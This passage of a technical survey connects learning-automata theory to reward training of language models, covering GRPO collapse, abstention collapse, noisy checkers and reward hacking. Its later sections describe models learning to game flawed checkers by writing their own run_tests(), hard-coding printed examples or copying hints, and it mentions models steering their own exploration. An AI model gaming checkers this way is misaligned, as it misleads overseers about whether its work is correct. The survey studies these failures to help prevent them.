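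This limit permits much larger learning rates than Lattimore's difficult case seems to allow, but the two results are compatible because the new bound includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions. For ten actions with a smallest gap of 0.1, a largest gap of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the constant is about 4 × 10^14 lost rewards. A learner that always took the worst action would need more than 10^14 trials to lose that much, so the bound is uninformative for any run of realistic length. In Lattimore's case, the number of actions increases with the logarithm of the number of trials, which makes the constant so large that the bound does not rule out the failure.

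Both *Small steps no more* and Lattimore's discrete-time paper suggest raising the learning rate during a run, the opposite of the 2004 remedy. Small updates matter most at the start, when a few chance rewards can decide which action takes the lead. Once the best action is well ahead, the plain gradient's updates shrink by themselves, and a higher rate would mainly save time. But the learner cannot observe whether the leading action is the best one.

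### When actions share parameters

The results so far apply to learners that keep a separate score for each action. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so its parameters affect many answers at once. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple version of this sharing, in which each action has a fixed list of features and its score is a weighted sum of them. The learner adjusts only the weights.

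Sharing can cause permanent failure even when the learner knows the exact gradient. In one of their examples, three actions pay 12, 8 and 4, and two weights x and y determine the scores:

- 8x for the action that pays 12;
- 2x + 5y for the action that pays 8;
- 2x + y for the action that pays 4.

A learner that starts at x = −3 and y = −1.2 nearly always takes the worst action, which pays 4. Its updates soon raise y, which favours the middle action, which pays 8. Each further unit of y lowers the worst action's score by 4 relative to the middle one, but lowers the best action's score by 5. As the learner moves away from the worst action, the best action's probability therefore shrinks even faster, and the policy settles on a reward of 8. The updates contain no randomness, so this failure is not due to bad luck, and a smaller learning rate would not prevent it.

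Researchers had usually judged such systems by their approximation error, the distance between the true rewards and the closest scores the features can produce. In this example the error is zero, since x = 1.5 and y = 1 give scores of exactly 12, 8 and 4. Lin and colleagues present another example with zero error in which the learner always succeeds. They also give two examples with errors of about 14.2 and 14.3. The learner always succeeds in the first but can fail in the second.

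Success depends more on whether some choice of weights puts the actions' scores in the same order as their rewards. In the successful example with a large error, four actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and one choice of weights gives them scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. These scores are in the right order despite having the wrong values, and from any starting point the learner can move from each action to the next better one. The failing example keeps the same rewards but swaps the features of the second and third actions. No weights can then produce the right order, and the learner can get stuck on the action with reward 8 because the only actions it can easily move to are worse.

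The three-action example has the right order and still fails, so the right order alone is not enough. Lin and colleagues prove that, under their full conditions on the features, the plain gradient reaches the best action with probability one, with noisy rewards and any constant learning rate. The conditions involve the true rewards, which the designer usually doesn't know. The theorem also requires the features to stay fixed, whereas a neural network changes its features as it learns.

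## Lost variety: absorption in language models trained by reward

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random with probabilities that depend on the question and the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text, and many then train it further by reward on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model attempts a problem several times, the program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a policy gradient makes the successful attempts more likely.

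A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of K answers. To get each answer's *advantage*, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then raises or lowers each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, within a limit on how far one update can go.

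If n of the K answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((K − n)/n) and each wrong one has −√(n/(K − n)). In a group of eight with two correct answers, these are 1.73 and −0.58. With seven correct answers, they are 0.38 and −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards do not change the model.

### How far the comparison with automata goes

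The model's actions are whole answers, or solution methods if answers that use the same method are grouped together. The checker is the environment. With a perfect checker, every reward probability is 1 or 0, but real checkers make mistakes. The comparison is useful but fails in several ways.

Unlike an automaton, whose state belongs to one problem, a language model uses the same parameters for every problem. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained models on 10,000 mathematics problems, with two passes through the set and eight answers per problem on each pass. Each model made only 16 attempts at each problem, too few for most of the automata described so far to settle. Much of what a model learns about a problem, and much of any tendency to lock in, must therefore come from its attempts at other problems.

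A language model's earlier training also makes some methods much more likely than others before reward training starts. Some correct methods may be so unlikely that the model never samples them.

Finally, many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the original model. A basic automaton has no such penalty. The penalty is a coefficient β times the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its original probability, averaged over the model's current answers. A learner that exactly maximised reward minus this penalty would multiply the original odds of each correct answer against each wrong one by e^(1/β), but would keep the original proportions among the correct answers.

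The theorems also assume that the update rule alone determines how the learner samples its actions. This assumption fails if a model able to reason about its training can influence what it explores, as Jang, Falck and colleagues found in *Exploration Hacking* (2026).

### The lottery among correct answers

Expected reward depends only on the total probability of correct answers, so a model that always gives the same correct answer has the same expected reward as one that divides its choices among a hundred of them. When several actions are equally rewarded, linear reward-inaction eventually settles on one of them at random, and the chance that it settles on a given action equals that action's starting probability. GRPO behaves similarly, but the probabilities are different.

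Take a learner that keeps a separate score for each answer, as in the softmax policies above. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so each answer's score changes by the learning rate η times the sum of its own advantages. Let q1 and q2 be the shares of two correct answers among all the correct ones. The gap between their scores then changes on average by

η(q1 − q2) × (average of √(n(K − n))).

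The more common answer extends its lead simply because the model samples it more often. Lochab and colleagues derive a similar formula that treats the advantage as a constant, but letting it vary shows when the lead grows. In groups of eight, the last factor is about 3.7 when the model is right half the time, 1.7 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%. Linear reward-inaction would keep shifting probability at random between the answers until one had all of it, but under GRPO most of the shift happens while the model is still making mistakes.

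To observe this, they built a learner with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and trained it for 300 updates. In five runs, the three correct outputs started with equal probabilities. In each run, one of them came to dominate, the first in three runs, the second in one and the third in one. Nothing distinguished the three at the start, so sampling noise alone must have determined which one dominated.

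Five more runs started with shares of 41%, 32% and 27% among the correct outputs, and another five with 57%, 29% and 14%. In all ten, the output with the largest starting share also finished with the largest share. Some variety remained. The final distributions over correct outputs had 32% of the maximum entropy, a standard measure of spread, in the first group and 16% in the second. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the reward curve would not have shown the loss of variety.

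Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different conclusion about GRPO. They model training with a replicator equation and compare three methods. STaR fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, and DPO trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For two correct answers with probabilities a and b, their analysis gives:

| Method | Average rate of change of ln(a/b) | What happens to the correct answers |
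|---|---|---|
| STaR | (a − b) / (total probability of correct answers) | An early lead grows until one answer remains |
| GRPO | 0 | Proportions drift at random until a few answers remain |
| DPO | Opposite in sign to ln(a/b) | Probabilities become equal, unless noise upsets the balance |

By this account, GRPO does not tend to favour the answer that is already most likely, and it loses variety only because of the noise in finite batches, as in the original equal-reward lottery.

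The two papers disagree because they measure updates differently. The replicator equation corresponds to the natural gradient, under which a rare answer gets fewer but larger updates, and the two effects cancel. The plain gradient on separate scores lacks this correction. In the small experiment, the leader won ten times out of ten, which supports the plain-gradient account because a fair lottery would produce that result with a probability below one in a thousand. But the experiment used the kind of learner that account describes. A language model with shared parameters fits neither account, so it is unclear how much of its loss of variety comes from amplification and how much from drift.

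The oldest remedy is a smaller learning step, and its effectiveness depends on this difference. If the model loses variety only through random drift, a small step slows the drift much more than it slows learning, so the model can become accurate before it loses much variety. If the average update favours the leading answer, that answer's lead grows on the same timescale as accuracy, and a smaller step slows both equally.

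A model that has lost variety gains less from repeated attempts at a hard problem, because the attempts resemble each other. It is also more fragile. If a model uses three correct methods equally often and one stops working, it still succeeds two thirds of the time, while a model that used only that method always fails. The same applies when a designer fixes a test to block a method that turned out to be an exploit.

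### Keeping several answers in use

The simplest fix is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. As in an ergodic scheme, the learner then has a single resting point at which every answer keeps some probability, so it continues to give a steady share of wrong answers.

That share can be large because there are so many wrong answers. In the analysis by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, a bonus of weight ε leaves each wrong answer e^(−1/ε) times as likely as each correct one, or about 1/22,000 as likely when ε = 0.1. But if a problem has ten correct answers and a million wrong ones, the model would still be wrong about 82% of the time. Lochab and colleagues tried four bonus weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best weight raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 0.2 percentage points, and the smallest lowered it by 1.5 points.

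Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar propose a second term that penalises the model for dividing its probability among similar correct answers. This term would favour ten different proofs over ten rewordings of one proof, which entropy alone would count as variety. They prove that, with both terms, an idealised learner converges to the same mixture of answers from any starting policy that gives every answer some probability. However, the designer has to supply the measure of similarity, and a model could satisfy a poor measure with superficial differences.

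*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* presents a method of the same name (UCPO) that keeps the total advantage of the correct answers in a group but gives a larger share to those with low probability under the model. It doesn't change the advantages of wrong answers. A weight τ controls the strength of the redistribution. For a learner with separate scores, the exact gradient of the UCPO objective begins to favour the rarer of two correct answers once the model is right more than 1 − τ of the time, which is 80% at the paper's setting of τ = 0.2. In practice, UCPO can only redistribute the advantages that GRPO assigns. These are all zero when every answer in a group is correct, so UCPO has no effect on problems the model has mastered.

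The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Single attempt correct: GRPO | Single attempt correct: UCPO | Solved within 64 attempts: GRPO | Solved within 64 attempts: UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

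The gains at 64 attempts are consistent but modest, and in the smallest model they came with a two-point drop in single-attempt accuracy. The largest improvement over GRPO that the paper highlights is ten points on the 2024 AIME competition, or three problems out of 30.

### When the majority sets the reward

Checked answers are expensive to collect, so some researchers use the model's own majority answer instead. The model writes a group of answers, and each one that matches the most common answer earns a reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this scheme has true absorbing states.

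If the model gives the same final answer every time, all the rewards in a group are equal, all the advantages are zero, and the rewards stop changing the parameters. This state is also stable, because if one answer in a group of eight differs, its advantage is −2.65 and the update makes it even rarer. With a real answer key, a lone correct answer would have an advantage of +2.65, and the model could recover.

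Shared parameters then spread the collapse to other questions. In the paper's model of the final layer, each possible answer has one adjustable term that counts toward its score on every question. When "1" is the majority answer on some questions, training raises its term. This makes "1" more likely on all the other questions, so it can become the majority answer on more of them.

In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, the average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to the maximum of 2 (one point for agreement and one for a readable format). Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to practically every question, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. In one example, the model correctly derived a sum of −5/3 but gave 1 as its final answer.

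The classical remedies would do little to prevent collapse here. The group resembles a team of automata that share one strategy and earn a reward for agreeing, and any unanimous answer is a Nash equilibrium. Smaller steps would make the model follow whichever answer leads at the start. Keeping a rival answer's probability at 1% or more would hardly ever give it a majority. Running several models and keeping the one with the highest reward would select a collapsed model. The 2004 theorem's guarantee for shrinking steps does not apply either, because it requires rewards that do not depend on the learner's own choices.

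Ye and colleagues instead prevent the reward from acting directly on the final answer. Their method still computes rewards from agreement but applies updates only to the reasoning tokens, so the model can increase agreement only by changing how it reasons. The reasoning could in principle collapse too, but they argue that this would incur a large KL penalty because many tokens would have to change. The penalty would discourage such a collapse but not rule it out.

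In the experiments, training with the mask stayed stable for ten passes through the data, and removing the mask brought the collapse back. Training also stayed stable with a partial mask that gave answer tokens a quarter of the usual update, but it slowly deteriorated at half and soon collapsed at three quarters. A stronger starting model delayed the problem but did not prevent it. With a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy under majority voting rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, while the masked version finished at 80.3%.

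### When the model may decline to answer

Language models often state falsehoods with confidence. One proposed remedy gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A model maximizes its expected score under this rule by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with a policy gradient can instead teach a model to decline almost everything.

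Let p be the probability of answering, v its log-odds and v0 the original log-odds. If the model is right with probability q, the score for answering averages (1 + λ)q − λ. The expected reward, less the KL penalty, changes with v at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v0)].

The factor p(1 − p) slows linear reward-inaction near its absorbing states, and here it also multiplies the anchor to the original model. As p approaches zero, the effects of both the reward and the anchor approach zero.

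The KL penalty is also weak at that end because even its total is small compared with the points lost by answering. If a model that originally answered 88% of questions comes to decline all of them, the total KL divergence is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.02 points per question. If the model is right 55% of the time, always answering at λ = 4.5 would lose it about 1.5 points per question.

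This would not matter much if the model had a separate p for every question, because it would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the hard ones, apart from a few near the threshold. The collapse also requires shared parameters, so that losses on hard questions lower the probability of answering easy ones. Finally, it requires a set of questions on which always answering loses points.

Che and colleagues assembled such a set and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on it three times. They tested the model on 500 other questions that it could answer well. The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates, although the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In a control run, they removed only the reward updates from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. The average reward rose from below zero toward zero during the collapse,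 so an observer might well mistake the collapse for improvement.

A single run with a model of 7 billion parameters collapsed just as quickly and stayed near a probability of 10^−4 for about 6,000 updates. It recovered between updates 6,300 and 7,900, and the median returned to 1.0. Che and colleagues therefore describe the collapsed state as metastable, not absorbing. Someone who stopped the run at update 5,000 could not have told which it was, as with a Tsetlin automaton that has a large memory.

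GRPO would add its own distortion. Once answers are rare, a group usually contains at most one, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the effect of the size of its reward. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a lone wrong one −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so the threshold for answering falls from the designer's 82% to 50%.

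One fix is to reverse the KL divergence, so that it averages over the original model's choices instead of the current model's. The penalty for never answering then becomes infinite, which puts a floor of order β under p. This is another form of the classical barrier. Che and colleagues prefer to remove the option of declining from training. The model must always answer and report its confidence c, and whoever deploys it discards answers below a chosen confidence. The model earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it scores best on average by reporting its confidence honestly.

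Used alone, that score would give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports its confidence honestly averages 0.79, but it could earn 1 by always answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. The designer must therefore add a reward for correctness with a weight above 1. With a weight of 2, the share of questions on which the 1.5-billion-parameter model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to around 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so confidence stated in words may not work as well.

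### Learning that stalls without a trap

A learner can also stay at a low reward while still trying every action. Allchin (2026) studied this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* with small neural networks that influence a hidden machine. In the parity task, a sequence of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. The agent earns a reward only if the finished sequence contains an even number of 1s.

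The last symbol decides the outcome. An agent that has kept count can always win when it controls that symbol and wins half the time otherwise, so the maximum success rate is 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 67% of the maximum. Any earlier choice loses its effect as soon as a random symbol follows it, unless the agent reacts to that symbol. An agent that has not yet learned to count therefore gets almost no signal that counting would help.

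With a simple policy-gradient method called A2C, agents stayed at 67% of the best possible reward even with five times the usual training. On a similar task, in which the sequence had to form a binary number divisible by three, the longer training raised reward from 51% to 95% of the best possible, and a test of the network's internal activity showed that it had begun to track the hidden count.

Allchin set out to detect agents that earn high reward through a shortcut without learning the state of the machine, but such agents were rare. Agents failed to learn the state of 106 of the 153 randomly generated machines, and they earned at least 85% of the best possible reward on only two of those 106. On most of the others, they performed poorly. Agents failed on 86 of the 103 machines in which no symbol ever erases the effect of earlier ones, as in parity, compared with 20 of the other 50.

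The agents already try both symbols often, so a floor on the action probabilities would not solve this problem. They lack a reward that reflects the value of a good choice. A stronger optimiser, PPO, reached about 80% of the best reward on parity, with wide variation between runs. Allchin also gave agents extra reward for each step that improved their chances, much like partial credit for a team of automata. Their networks then tracked parity about as well as networks trained directly to predict the hidden state. But computing that reward requires knowing how the hidden machine works. On a harder counting task, revealing the machine's state on a random tenth of the steps and training the network to predict it was enough to bring reward to 93% of the best.

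## When the reward signal is wrong: noisy checkers and reward hacking

The convergence theorems are only about the reward the learner receives, so the "best" action in them is the one a checker accepts most often, even if another action produces better work.

Suppose the checker accepts good work with probability t and bad work with probability f. An action that produces good work with probability g then brings a reward with probability

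tg + f(1 − g) = f + (t − f)g.

If t is larger than f, the action that most often produces good work also earns the most reward. If the two are equal, all actions earn the same reward, and linear reward-inaction settles on one of them at random. If t is smaller than f, the ranking reverses, and an ε-optimal automaton will very probably settle on the action that least often produces good work.

### Rejecting good work and accepting bad work

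A checker that rejects some good work but never accepts bad work (f = 0) multiplies every action's reward probability by t. Norman proved that under linear reward-inaction, the risk of absorption into the wrong action depends only on the ratio of the reward probabilities. These mistakes therefore don't change the risk, but the automaton needs 1/t times as many trials.

Tsetlin's automaton is less robust to such mistakes, because its guarantee holds only if the better action is rewarded at least half the time. If the checker rejects 40% of good work in the 0.8/0.6 example, the reward probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.36. The automaton can then take the better action at most 87.5% of the time, however much memory it has.

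Accepting bad work does more damage to linear reward-inaction, because the worse action produces more bad work and so is wrongly rewarded more often. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the reward probabilities become 0.78 and 0.66. Their ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.18, and by Norman's bounds the risk of absorption at the worse action with a step of 0.1 rises from about 5% to between 15% and 16%.

Reducing the step to 0.059 brings the upper bound back to 6%, but the averaged rule then needs about 650 trials to move p from 0.5 to 0.99, compared with 230 for the original step and a perfect checker.

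### A rare hack

The checker described so far treats all bad work alike. Most real checkers have flaws, and a hack is bad work that passes unusually often because of one. Suppose a learner writes honest code that passes 78% of the time. It can also exploit a flaw in the checker. The exploit never produces working code but passes 95% of the time. At first the learner tries it on only 1% of trials.

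The exploit is now the better-rewarded action, so the designer would prefer wrong absorption. The chance of locking onto the exploit lies between the two values of

(1 − e^(−0.01x/λ)) / (1 − e^(−x/λ))

for x = 0.382 and x = 0.408. The table compares it with the risk of ordinary wrong absorption in the previous example. Norman did not consider hacks, and no experiment lies behind the percentages. They come from putting these reward probabilities into the 1968 bounds.

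| Learning step λ | Settles on the 0.66 action instead of the 0.78 one, from even odds | Settles on the exploit, from a 1% start | Trials for the averaged rule to raise the exploit from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% to 16% | about 4% | 270 |
| 0.01 | less than one in 10 million | 32% to 34% | 2,700 |
| 0.001 | practically never | 98% | 27,000 |

A smaller step reduces the risk of absorption into the wrong action, but it also makes the automaton much more likely to lock onto a rare exploit. With a step of 0.1, a few early rewards for honest code make the exploit so unlikely that the automaton usually never tries it again. With a step of 0.001, the automaton keeps trying the exploit long enough to learn its advantage. For small steps, the chance of locking onto the exploit is roughly 1 − e^(−0.4p/λ), where p is the exploit's starting probability and λ is the step size. Making the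 exploit ten times rarer gives the same protection as making the step ten times larger.

The safe shrinking steps from 2004 and the plain softmax gradient do even worse by this measure, since both would converge to the exploit in every run, though this could take a very long time.

With a step of 0.001, the averaged rule raises the exploit's probability only from 1% to about 5% in the first 10,000 trials, so a learner whose training ended there would still mostly avoid the exploit. A designer who instead relied on a large step to suppress a rare exploit would be depending on luck, because a large step also suppresses a good method that starts out rare and would lock in an exploit that started out common.

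### When a higher score means worse work

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues distinguished the reward an agent observes from the true reward. They proved that if nothing limits how the two may differ, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

An example with two actions shows why. Suppose that only the first action has any true value in one world and only the second does in another, but the observed rewards are the same in both. The learner will then take the first action at the same rate in both worlds. If that rate is 80%, it loses 20% of the available value in the first world and 80% in the second. Choosing between the actions with equal probability minimizes its worst-case loss, at 50%.

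Everitt and colleagues found two partial solutions, which are to give the agent other evidence about the true reward, or to have it choose at random among many high-scoring options instead of taking the highest. If ten of the hundred highest-scoring options are hacks, an agent choosing at random from the hundred will pick a hack 10% of the time, whereas the highest-scoring option may well be a hack.

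Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked a related question in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022): when can a designer improve a proxy without any risk to the true reward? They call a proxy hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin adopt this definition in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). If the learner may mix its actions in any proportions, and neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the mixtures in the same order as the true reward.

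For a single repeated choice, this means that the proxy must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the true value. The formula f + (t − f)g has that form when t is larger than f. Under that condition, even a very noisy checker is hackable only if its error rates differ between actions.

Even when a proxy ranks the individual actions correctly, a policy change that raises the proxy can lower the true value. Suppose three actions have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. A policy that takes the best action 70% of the time and the worst 30% of the time averages 0.7 on both measures. Switching to the middle action every time raises the proxy average to 0.8 but lowers the true average to 0.5.

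However, a learner will not necessarily make that switch. Under linear reward-inaction, the expected true value changes on each trial by λ times the covariance between the actions' true values and their reward probabilities, weighted by the current action probabilities. If true value and reward probability rank the actions in the same order, this covariance is never negative, so the expected true value never falls.

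An exploit can cause the share of good work to start falling partway through training while the reward keeps rising. In the earlier example with an exploit added, the learner chooses among careful work (good 80% of the time, accepted 78%), careless work (good 60%, accepted 66%) and the exploit (never good, accepted 95%). It starts with probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. Under the averaged rule, the share of good work rises from 69% to about 71% over the first 6/λ trials, as careful work displaces careless work. The exploit then begins to displace both, and the share of good work falls to 50% after 20/λ trials and 19% after 30/λ. The reward rises throughout all 30/λ trials.

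### Random errors in training a language model

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the t − f threshold on a language model. They first derived the average behaviour of GRPO for a checker with fixed error rates. If a problem has one correct answer and one wrong one, and b is the probability of the wrong one, then b falls at a rate proportional to

[(t − f)/σ] × b²(1 − b)²,

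where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything in this expression except t − f is positive, so t − f alone sets the direction. With many possible answers and t smaller than f, correct answers die out and the most common wrong answer takes over.

The paper concludes that as long as t is larger than f, the checker's mistakes change the speed of learning but not its final outcome. A checker with t − f = 0.5 would need roughly twice as much training as a perfect one.

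They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They ran hidden tests on each answer and then flipped the verdict at random with fixed probabilities. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first attempt. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, after two passes through the training problems.

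| Good answers accepted (t) | Bad answers accepted (f) | t − f | Accuracy after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction of change fits the threshold better than the speed does. By the formula, a checker with t − f = −0.1 should have a weaker effect than one with t − f = 0.3, but the first destroyed nearly all of the model's ability in the time the second took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have begun to write answers longer than the limit. Those answers automatically received no reward, which would have lowered t further.

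Of the two checkers with t − f = 0.3, the one that rejected 70% of good answers did less harm than the one that accepted 70% of bad ones, as with linear reward-inaction. Rad and colleagues connect this to their results on late training, but those results predict faster learning from the checker that never rejects good answers. The difference more likely comes from early training. When a model solves few problems, a checker that accepts no bad answers gives few rewards, so σ is small and GRPO magnifies each reward. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the average pull toward the correct answer is about 2.3 times as strong with this checker as with the other in very large groups, and about 1.25 times as strong in groups of eight.

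"Rate, not fate" describes average behaviour, which leaves out wrong absorption, where a run settles on the worse action. In the 0.8/0.6 example, noise triples a fixed-step automaton's risk of wrong absorption, so it still changes the outcome of some runs. In the language-model experiment, every noisy run with t above f was improving but remained behind the noise-free runs, and the researchers make no claim about where the noisy runs would have ended.

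They also calculate that a KL penalty would replace total success or total collapse with a stable mixture, but this mixture is worse than the original model whenever t is less than f. The penalty limits the harm a misleading checker can do, but it doesn't make the checker useful.

Each flip in the experiment was independent, and every wrong answer had the same chance of being accepted, so no answer was a hack. Rad and colleagues advise developers to estimate t − f early in training, but that estimate would not have revealed the rare exploit described above. At the start of that example, the checker accepts 90% of good work (t) and about 33% of bad work (f), a difference of 0.57. The difference stays positive until the exploit makes up 71% of all attempts, when it accounts for enough of the bad work to push f above t.

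### Hacks in the training record

Moya and colleagues study a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Hacks get the same reward as correct answers. They ask when the hacks' share of accepted answers, q, grows under the exact gradient.

Their condition has two parts. *Hack bias* is the push towards hacks that comes from rewarding them, and it grows with q. *Leakage* is the side effect of learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones. Leakage is positive and adds to the bias if the same parameter change also favours hacks over correct answers. If the change has the opposite effect, leakage is negative and may outweigh the bias.

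In a learner with separate scores for one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, the log-odds of the hack against the correct answer change at a rate proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the hack's share of accepted answers. The hack therefore gains on the correct answer only if it already makes up more than half of the accepted answers. Lochab and colleagues observed the same advantage among correct answers for whichever answer is already more common. In learners with shared parameters, leakage can lower the one-half threshold.

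Moya and colleagues simulated choice problems with shared parameters, starting the hacked share at 10%, 30% or 50%. Reward rose in all three cases. Correctness improved throughout when the share started at 10%, improved at first and then declined when it started at 30%, and declined from the beginning when it started at 50%.

They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. Before the reward training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

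The reward record could not have revealed this. If all accepted answers were correct in one version of the training run and some were hacks in another, the checker would give identical rewards in both, so the record of answers, rewards and parameters would have the same distribution. An alarm based only on that record would go off equally often in the two cases. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based on the record can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without reducing correct answers, because the same record fits a run in which the hacks and the correct answers are swapped. This applies Everitt and colleagues' argument to the training logs of a language model.

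The proof concerns guarantees that hold for every possible standard of correctness. A person who sees that an answer copied the hint can still recognise the hack, but they are using knowledge of the task that the record does not contain.

Their remedy, *projected audit correction*, adds such knowledge through audits that reveal whether some accepted answers are correct. At each update it proceeds as follows:

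1. It finds the direction in which the probability of the audited hacks would fall fastest.
2. It removes from that direction any part that would change the total probability of acceptance.
3. It adds a multiple of the remainder to the usual update.

The correction leaves the total probability of acceptance unchanged to first order, so any probability that hacks lose goes to correct answers. Correctness reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. These audits were always right, and the task had one simple hack. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers would be expensive for work that only an expert can judge.

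### When the hack takes over

The rare-hack calculation suggests measuring how often a model hacks before training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) checked how well that rate predicts what happens once training starts. They collected 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, covering 33 combinations of settings and more than 19 million attempts by two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

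The researchers deliberately left flaws in the checkers. In most runs, the prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would evaluate the model's solution, but did not show its code. The model could write its own version, and the checker would run that version and accept any solution that passed. In the remaining runs, the checker also accepted code that passed only the examples printed in the problem, so the model could hard-code those answers. A successful hack earned the same reward as a correct solution.

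Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. Some of them took much longer, and some models that hardly hacked at first found the flaw and quickly exploited it more often. For the same initial model, the onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

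This is less at odds with the automaton than it may seem. Under the averaged version of linear reward-inaction, the time for an exploit to grow from probability p to one half is

ln[(1 − p)/p] / [λ × (gap in reward probability)].

The wait before onset depends only on the logarithm of the starting probability. Cutting that probability from 1% to 0.1% lengthens the wait by 50%, while halving the gap doubles it. A model that hacks often but also solves many problems honestly can therefore reach the onset later than a model that does neither. Under the plain softmax gradient, the same cut in starting probability makes the wait about nine times as long, so this explanation may not fully apply to GRPO.

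The gap also helps explain why starting with easy problems tended to make hacking begin earlier in these experiments. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. In the earlier example, if honest code worked only 20% of the time, the checker would accept it 42% of the time instead of 78%, and the exploit would reach one half about three times as fast.

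Sampling more attempts at each problem could also make hacking start earlier. If a model hacks in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including a hack, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. The larger group reflects more accurately what the checker rewards, including its flaws.

The experiments measure onset within a limited number of training steps, where a smaller step size mainly delays it. They therefore do not test the prediction that smaller step sizes make lock-in more likely in the long run.

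Hacks also spread between problems, and an automaton has nothing equivalent. To model this spread, Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that gives each problem its own probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. At each step, it samples attempts at some problems, then adjusts the probabilities for every problem using effects estimated from real training runs. SimHack resembles a large team of automata in which rewarding one also changes the others' probabilities.

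After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the onset for the larger model under eight other combinations of settings. Its predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. An estimate from five actual training runs with the target settings was off by 23.5%, which gives an idea of how much the onset varies by chance.

The simulator also estimates which problems spread hacking the most. When the flaw was that code only had to pass the printed examples, ordinary wrong code that happened to pass them was fairly common at first, and hard-coding was much rarer. But hard-coding came to dominate, so a behaviour's initial frequency was a poor guide even to which bad behaviour would become most common.

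Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, these delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings, and accuracy before the onset was slightly higher. The checker was still flawed, but the delay left more time to repair it or stop training.

### A penalty for the hacks that show

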